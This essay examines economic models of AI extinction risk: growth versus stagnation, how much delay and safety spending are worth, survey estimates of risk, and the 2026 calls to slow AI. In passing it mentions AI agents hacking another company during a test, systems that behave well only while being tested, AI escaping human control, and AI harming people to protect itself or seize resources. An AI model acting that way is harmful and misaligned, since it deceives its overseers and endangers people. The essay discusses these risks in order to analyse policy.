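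Faster progress reduces the time that people spend at each dangerous level. If humanity has to live through 100 years of 0.1% annual risk before better technology makes it safe, the total risk is about 10%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the total risk would be about 5%. Without the acceleration, people would have faced the same dangers later and for longer, though they might think it was a mistake because they saw the annual risk rise sooner. Similarly, a disaster that returned the world to the technology of 1924 might lower the risk for a while, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

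If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth. If all the risk comes from the level of technology, and everything that affects safety speeds up together, acceleration can't reduce the chance of permanent survival. Aschenbrenner makes a stronger claim in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

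Jones also judges growth by a different standard from Trammell and Aschenbrenner. He looks for the growth rate that gives people the highest expected utility, whereas they mostly ask how growth changes the chance that humanity survives indefinitely.

### Buying safety

Getting through the dangerous levels faster helps only if safer ones follow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting them is that richer people will pay more for safety. Let A be the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x the share of it that they keep. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending money on it or by banning profitable but dangerous techniques. Consumption is then A × x, and the annual risk is

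δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how fast better technology raises the risk, and β measures how fast the risk falls as people give up consumption.

A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety so as to maximise discounted utility. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so she gives up none and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, she begins to give up consumption and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

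In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the planner discounts the future at 2%. The annual risk is 0.1% today and climbs to a little under 0.2% in about 25 years. It then falls by around half a percent of its value each year, so it takes roughly 650 years from the peak to reach 1% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving permanently is about 65%. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's risk from a figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and chose α = 1 and β = 2 partly to make the curve easy to see.

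A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. If people expect growth to stay faster, the planner also has a more valuable future to protect, and so may become more careful straight away.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a richer planner with a more patient one, since both would sacrifice more for safety. In their simulation, patience improves the chance of survival much more. By a rough calculation, doubling the level of technology overnight would raise that chance from 65% to 68%, while halving the discount rate would raise it to about 78%. Patience only makes the planner more careful, whereas better technology also adds to the danger.

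### When permanent survival is possible

In this model, humanity has a positive chance of surviving permanently if and only if γ is above 1. That result depends on several other assumptions:

- Technology keeps growing at a constant percentage rate.
- Better technology raises the risk if x stays the same (α > 0).
- Each further sacrifice of consumption buys less safety than the last (β > 1).
- Safety can keep up with technology (β > α).
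- The planner always makes the best choice of x, although she may discount the future at any positive rate.

The condition β > α means that when technology improves, people can lower the risk without consuming less, by putting all the extra output into safety. If β were less than or equal to α, the annual risk could fall to zero only if consumption also fell to zero, which would itself destroy civilisation.

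The requirement that γ be above 1 comes from the trade-off the planner faces once she starts spending on safety. Keeping 1% more consumption gives a benefit proportional to c^(1−γ). It also raises the annual risk δ by β%, which causes an expected loss proportional to βδV, where V is the value of humanity's whole future. The annual risk she chooses is therefore proportional to c^(1−γ)/V. When γ is above 1, V levels off because utility is bounded, while c^(1−γ) keeps shrinking as people get richer. The annual risk then falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the total over all future years is finite.

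The next table compares this with Jones's simple model, assuming that the danger he models strikes everyone at once. The last column uses the simulation's values for everything except γ.

| γ | Jones's simple model | Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Growth never stops, and catastrophe is certain | Annual risk settles at 0.5%, and catastrophe is certain |
| 1 | Growth stops at 55 times today's consumption, and survival is possible | Annual risk falls too slowly, and catastrophe is certain |
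| 2 | Growth stops at 1.57 times today's consumption, and survival is possible | Annual risk eventually falls by about 0.7% a year, and survival is possible |

Under log utility, the annual extinction risk after t years is about 1/t. Humanity has an even chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 2,000, the same chance of surviving from 2,000 to 4,000, and so on for each doubling, so it eventually goes extinct.

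With γ at 0.5, growth shortens humanity's expected future. The planner eventually accepts a 0.5% annual risk, at which humanity can expect to last another 200 years. If technology stopped at today's level, the annual risk would stay at 0.1% and humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, but stagnation is the better choice for anyone who wants to postpone it.

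Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Chetty's work on labour supply among their evidence that γ is above 1, although his average estimate was about 1 or a little less. Survival also depends on the value of γ when people are far richer than today. If γ fell to 1 once people were ten times richer, catastrophe would be certain, and their behaviour today would not reveal this.

Growth also has to be fast enough. If technology grew only like a power of time, t^k, survival would require

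k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

The paper prints α − β in the denominator, but its derivation gives β − α. With the simulation's values, k has to be above 5. If growth is slower than that, people get richer too gradually for the annual risks to add up to a finite total.

### Danger from having a technology, danger from inventing it

Some risks come from taking a new step, such as switching on an AI more capable than any before it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add this kind of risk by letting the annual risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Suppose technology advances twice as fast, so that humanity covers the same ground in half the time, and that people make no extra effort at safety. The total risk depends on ζ:

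- If ζ is 0, speed has no effect on the annual risk, so the total is halved.
- If ζ is 1, the annual risk doubles for half as long, so the total stays the same.
- If ζ is 2, the annual risk quadruples for half as long, so the total doubles.

Jones's first AI model corresponds to ζ = 1. Each percentage gain in consumption carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, so a planner can reduce total risk only by stopping earlier. If all risk comes from new steps, stopping completely is always safest.

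Safety spending can change the effect of speed. Once the planner is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

When β is 2, raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the limit from 3 to 2. So a higher γ, which makes people more cautious as they get richer, also makes speeding up less likely to help. When γ is high, each cut in consumption makes the remaining consumption much more valuable, so the planner responds to a burst of new danger with only a small extra sacrifice. This result also assumes that one safety measure can cover several experiments, as testing waste water for new viruses does, unlike protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

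Both kinds of danger probably exist. Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1% annual risk, and new steps add a further risk that rises with the square of the growth rate and equals 1% a year when growth is 10%. Suppose also that humanity becomes safe once consumption reaches ten times today's level.

| Growth rate | Years to reach safety | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 460 | 38% |
| 2% | 115 | 15% |
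| 3.2% | 72 | 14% |
| 10% | 23 | 22% |

In this invented example, growth is safest at the rate that makes the two annual risks equal. That rate is well above zero but far below the 10% that Jones imagines for AI, and it is only slightly safer than ordinary growth. If existing technology carried no risk, slower growth would always be safer.

According to the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that this rate can be finite if faster progress makes each step more dangerous, but stays positive as long as existing technology carries any risk (quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). How high it is depends on the sizes of the risks from existing technology and from faster progress, which nobody has measured.

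Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to a company building increasingly capable AI. If the company slows down, it spends more months operating models that are already dangerous, and each advance is as risky as before. The extra time makes people safer only if researchers use it to find better protection.

### Thorstad's objection

The idea that present dangers are temporary is called the "time of perils", a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much the value of reducing extinction risk can depend on this idea. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human existence. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries.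 If it lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth 2.8.

Thorstad calls the existential risk Kuznets curve probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he doesn't think it succeeds. His first objection is to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version, in which risk rises with how much people consume. That fits climate change, but the dangers that worry people most, such as rogue AI and engineered diseases, come from advances in technology. A society that cared less about consumption would not necessarily stop developing dangerous technologies.

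Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their newer model is robust to this criticism. In that model, the annual risk rises directly with the level of technology, and the curve still appears. People can know how to make something dangerous and still pay to guard against it or ban its use.

This answers the objection about consumption but not Thorstad's doubt that safety can be bought. His example is asteroids. Full protection would require the ability to deflect a large one, but people could use the same ability to steer one towards Earth, so some experts on existential risk think the research is a bad idea. The newer model rules out this kind of problem by assuming that β is greater than α. That assumption may also fail for an AI that has already escaped human control, because people could no longer make themselves safer by deciding not to use it. Aschenbrenner acknowledged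 in his original draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research had rapidly diminishing returns.

Thorstad also doubts that governments would spend enough on safety even if they could, since each has reason to leave the cost to others. If the world consisted of 20 equal countries and each considered only its own citizens, they would start spending on safety about a century later than a world planner would in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. By a rough calculation, the chance of permanent survival would fall from 65% to around 2%.

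Faster growth would still lower the total risk in this example, because each country still becomes more cautious as it gets richer. Neglect of safety alone therefore doesn't make slower growth the better choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slower growth would reduce the total risk from existing technology only if the failure of policy were severe and lasting.

In one example, safety improves with time, whatever happens to technology. The annual risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, humanity has a 14% chance of surviving permanently. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, it has no chance. Something similar would happen if governments needed decades to learn how to regulate a technology, or if safety research took years and more money couldn't speed it up. Rivalry between countries could also prevent wealth from bringing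 safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to develop dangerous weapons however much their citizens consume.

Estimating γ alone therefore can't settle the disagreement. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that the time of perils has so far "largely been asserted without strong defense", and present their model as an economic justification for it. In a later version of his argument, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad still considers it poorly supported.

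### Speeding up everything or only some things

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration applies when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. They point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar point about AI. If an AI that transforms the economy could arrive soon, getting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones for even a few years could be valuable.

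2PM concludes much more broadly that pausing when danger already exists "merely increases exposure time". This doesn't follow for a pause that affects only the most dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

A pause on advanced AI would also leave the rest of the economy growing. In Jones's second AI model, people who refuse AI still get 2% growth, so their consumption doubles every 35 years and they become more willing to pay for safety. AI could make them richer sooner, but they would have to take its risks first, while they were poorer and more willing to accept danger.

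## Do the models say to halt AI, slow it or pay for safety?

To turn a highest acceptable risk into advice, someone must compare it with the actual risk. Nobody can measure that risk, and the best available substitute is a survey. AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed AI researchers for the fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster, and the mean was 18.3%. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

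Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and they disagreed widely. According to the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

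The survey question also doesn't match the δ in Jones's models. Its 2023 wording covers "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, which δ excludes. If such outcomes made up half of the 10%, the extinction risk would be 5%. But δ is the risk once the dangerous AI is in use, and the researchers also allowed for the chance that nobody ever builds it. Someone who answers 10% and thinks there is a 50% chance of such an AI being built believes that using it would carry a 20% risk.

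A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked experts between May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Extinction within such a period would be no more likely. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

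### Which planners would refuse

In a one-time gamble, expected utility depends only on the planner's overall probability of extinction, so she should average the possible estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she thought every researcher in the AI Impacts survey equally likely to be right, she would use their mean estimate of 18% rather than 10%. The table applies both figures to the cutoffs from Jones's second model.

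| What a successful AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | Accept (35%) | Refuse (4.9%) | Refuse (1.9%) |
| Infinite consumption | Accept (93%) | Refuse (7.1%) | Refuse (2.6%) |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | Accept (57%) | Accept (29%) | Accept (26.5%) |

No planner's verdict changes between a risk of 7.1% and 26.5%, a range that includes both 10% and 18%. Two experts whose estimates fall in that range can therefore disagree about the danger but agree on what a given planner should do. Every planner in the table accepts a risk below 1.9%, and the most optimistic quarter of the researchers put the risk below that level.

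For a planner with γ at 2 or 3, the decision depends on AI's medical benefits. With γ at 2, she accepts a 10% extinction risk if a successful AI has at least a 17% chance of halving mortality, and an 18% risk if that chance is about 50%. With γ at 3, she needs chances of 27% and 60% to accept the same two risks. As before, these benefits count only if people couldn't get the same medicine from safer AI.

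### What a year of delay is worth

In these models, a planner who refuses the gamble refuses it forever. Accepting it therefore shows only that launching now is better than never launching, and waiting a year might be better still.

Suppose that launching AI today carries a 10% risk of extinction, flow utility is 6 and the effective discount rate is 2%, so the coming year accounts for about 2% of the value of the whole future. With γ at 2, infinite consumption would raise flow utility to 7. Launching now gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, in every year. Waiting means living with 6 for one more year, which loses 2% of the difference between 6.3 and 6, or 0.006. Each percentage point cut from the risk gains almost 0.07. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, from 10% to 9.91%.

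Under log utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption would raise flow utility from 6 to 10. Extinction risk lowers the expected utility to 9, so waiting loses 2% of the difference between 9 and 6, or 0.06. Each percentage point of risk removed adds almost 0.1, so the delay is justified if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points.

The general rule is short. The cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay is approximately

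r × (δ* − δ)

where r is the effective discount rate and δ* − δ is the margin by which the gamble is acceptable. In the example the cutoffs are 14% and 40%, so the margins are about 4 and 30 points. Even a planner who would accept near-certain extinction rather than go without AI should wait a year for a cut of 2 percentage points. Both examples also assume that the economy stands still in the meantime. With ordinary growth, waiting costs less, and the planner with γ at 2 would refuse a 10% risk anyway.

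How long the planner should wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a planner with log utility would wait about four years and launch at a risk of 6.6%, although she would accept 40% if the choice were now or never. A planner with γ at 2 would wait about 14 years and launch at 2.3%. If research removed a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the log planner would launch immediately and the planner with γ at 2 would wait five years. The people in Bostrom's model lose more by waiting, because they count only their own lives and some of them die each year.

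All of this assumes that researchers use the time, that the AI does no harm before the launch and that nobody else launches first.

### Learning before adopting

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the technology gets no safer, because people may find out how dangerous it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful, for instance through misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, and some of the damage can't be undone. The best policy is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and typically faster later.

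Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth calls for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. In Jones's models, faster growth always raises the risk worth taking. The results differ because a more productive technology can also do more damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, while Jones holds the extinction risk from using AI (δ) fixed when he varies the growth rate.

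The value of learning can be large for extinction too. Suppose an AI design has a 10% chance of being lethal and a 90% chance of being safe, and a test would show which. The test wouldn't make the design any safer, but it would let the planner reject a lethal one. With the same utilities as in the delay example, she should be willing to wait up to 55 years for the result when γ is 2, and up to nine years under log utility. No real test would be perfect, and a capable system might behave well only during testing.

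In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans disputes the general case for delay. People often discover a technology's harms only by using it, so adopting AI faster would reveal problems sooner. The argument is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. Many accidents do teach people about harms before the damage is irreparable. In the summer of 2026, for example, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company during a test, and other developers then reported similar incidents. But nobody could learn from an extinction, so Gans's argument supports using weaker systems widely and gives no reason to hurry with a system whose first serious failure could cause one.

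### How much to spend on safety

The planner in Jones's AI gamble could not pay for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it less dangerous.

Jones starts with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He doesn't claim that the country gave up the right amount, and much of the loss was not deliberately accepted in exchange for safety. The comparison mainly shows that people have accepted large economic losses to avoid risks of this size.

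Jones uses the value of a statistical life to reach a bigger number, $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the danger is 20 years away, people could spread the payments over those years, at a little over 5% of GDP a year. That would be the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and the money might remove only part of it.

Jones therefore models the effect of spending. If people spend x on safety, the extinction risk is

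δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove and α measures how well the money works. In his main case, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending equal to one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The danger strikes once, after ten years, and γ is 2. The planner counts only people alive today and spends until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

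On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best budget is 5.9%. More effective spending can lower the best budget, because less money is needed.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he chose.

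| Simulations | Average spending, share of GDP | Runs in which spending nothing is best | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, people alive today only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, and a future generation as large as today's population | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0–10%, people alive today only | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations are given no weight. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In his main case, that would be true if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the money were only a fifth as effective.

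### A problem with the time units

These budgets seem too high for the risks Jones assumes. Average US consumption in his calibration is $56,000, so 15.8% of it is about $8,800 a year, or $88,000 over ten years. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, less than half of what they would pay.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods, so the planner counts ten years of sacrifice as if it were one. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP.

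With everything measured in years, the first dollar spent on safety in Jones's main case returns only 42 cents, and the best budget is zero. The case for spending then depends much more on the size of the risk. If nothing else changes, the planner should spend something once the initial risk is above 2.4%, and 1% of GDP a year when it reaches 2.6%. Risks of 5%, 10% and 20% justify spending 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% of GDP, the same budgets that Jones gives for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. By a rough calculation, only about 15% of the runs in the table's first row would justify any spending, and about half of those in the last row.

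So Jones's conclusion still holds for anyone who accepts the median researcher's 10% estimate, but no longer holds for a selfish planner who puts the risk at 1%, unless spending reduces the risk more than Jones assumes. If spending one year's GDP removed 90% of the removable risk instead of half, she should spend 1.4% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation, as in the table's second row, would also restore the conclusion and justify spending 2.7%. In January 2026 Gilson still reported Jones's original figures, an average of slightly more than 8% of GDP and a recommended minimum of 1%, which is more than $310 billion a year.

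Risk aversion has little effect on the best safety budget. With an initial risk of 10% and the units corrected, the best budget is 18% of GDP under log utility, 16% when γ is 2 and 14% when γ is 3. The value of life is set from evidence on what people pay for safety, whatever γ is, so γ affects only how much it hurts them to give up a large part of their income. The log planner, who tolerates the most risk, therefore also spends the most to reduce it. If a successful AI raised flow utility as in the delay example, the budget would rise to 24% for the log planner, who has a better future to protect, and to 17% when γ is 2.

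Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk whether or not utility is bounded. Their calculations assume a very high value of life, but the pattern doesn't depend on that assumption. A planner who is unsure of γ therefore has a clearer reason to pay for safety than to halt AI.

### Would anyone pay, and would it work?

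Chevalier accepts Jones's central point that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but notes that he doesn't say who would do it. People who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves first, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens. But a country that makes AI less likely to kill everyone protects the whole world at its own expense, as it would by deflecting an asteroid. Poorer countries, which gain more from each extra dollar, might even take greater risks with AI if rich ones held back.

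Chevalier's example of asteroid defence suggests that public support alone wouldn't solve this. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, yet spending on it implied a value per life of about a tenth of Jones's benchmark. If governments applied that lower value to AI, the minimum risk at which Jones's corrected model justifies any spending would rise from 2.4% to 24%. She adds that Congress and the president kept up funding for planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

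Gans raises a more basic doubt in a blog post about the conference where Jones presented the paper. He argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. (He gives Jones's figure as $100 billion, but the paper has $100,000 per person.) If he is right about the method, safety would require giving up growth instead of funding research. Jones's framework can handle that, as the Covid comparison shows, because forgone income is as much a sacrifice as money spent.

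Gans then concludes that if AI is so valuable that nobody will slow it down, nobody will threaten its existence either, so it would have no reason to kill people in self-defence. But an AI could also harm people to get the energy and materials they live on, the danger Growiec and Prettner stress, and its usefulness would not prevent that. The value of AI in general also doesn't protect any particular system, since companies regularly replace their models.

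The effectiveness of spending remains the weakest number in the calculation. Jones's formula assumes that the first dollar reduces risk the most and that each further dollar reduces it less. Real safety research might start with a few cheap and very useful projects, then run out of trained people long before it absorbed $310 billion a year. If so, a modest budget could be well worth it even when the formula puts optimal spending at zero, and a huge budget could be wasteful even when the formula supports it.

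### Who decides

No planner is in charge of AI, and the companies that build it collect part of the gains and bear only part of the losses. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a dangerous technology inefficiently when they ignore some of the damage to others, and that rules which treat all sectors alike help but generally don't make adoption efficient.

The extinction case is unusual because the people who run the companies would die too. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10–25% in interviews, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, and have kept building. The prospect of consuming more can hardly explain this. Someone who already consumes a thousand times the US average would accept a 15% risk of death to consume ten times as much under log utility, but only about a 1 in 8,000 risk with γ at 2. The leaders may hope for much longer lives, care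 about things other than consumption, or believe that their rivals would go ahead anyway.

Jones told Gilson that this last belief creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose γ is 3 and AI would raise flow utility from 6 to its ceiling of 6.5. The extinction risk is 10% if a careful company launches, and 12% if it stands aside and a careless rival launches. The careful company's owner launches because her expected utility is 5.85 if she does and 5.72 if she doesn't, although it would be 6 if nobody launched. Her aversion to risk doesn't stop her, because the rival would expose her to the risk anyway.

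Differences of opinion have a similar effect even without rivalry. Suppose ten developers could each launch alone, and all have a γ of 3 and would refuse any risk above 1.9%. Suppose also that each shares the risk estimate of a randomly chosen researcher from the AI Impacts survey. Since a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is about 94%.

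Jones suggests taxing specialised AI chips to pay for safety research, and controlling advanced AI through international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. He concedes that controlling AI may be harder than preventing nuclear war if billions of people could misuse it.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the same dilemma. They wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace the most advanced AI. They were asking for the ability to delay, which the planner in an economic model already has.

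In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told his staff he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly called for slower development and outside evaluators, according to a Bloomberg article in Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules. Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model for a time. An expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

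These statements show no sign that anyone used a calculation like Jones's. Hubinger gave a probability but no maximum that the benefits would justify, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave neither. Jones's estimate of what to spend did reach newspaper readers, for instance in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, which put it at about $300 billion a year.

Polls suggest that much of the public prefers delay. In mid-September, the pollster Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries whether developers should pause more powerful AI or carry on. Between 45% and 51% chose a pause, and 31% to 40% chose to carry on, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll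 in which 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar plan, including its permanent ban.

Researchers are also divided. Almost 40% of the 103 who answered an October survey by the publication Cybernews wanted development of the most advanced AI to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

A preference for slowing down fits the delay calculation, in which both cautious and bold planners would wait a year for a small cut in risk. We can infer little about γ from that preference, because the reported questions didn't state how large the risk or the gains would be. But in the Public First poll, nearly half of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.
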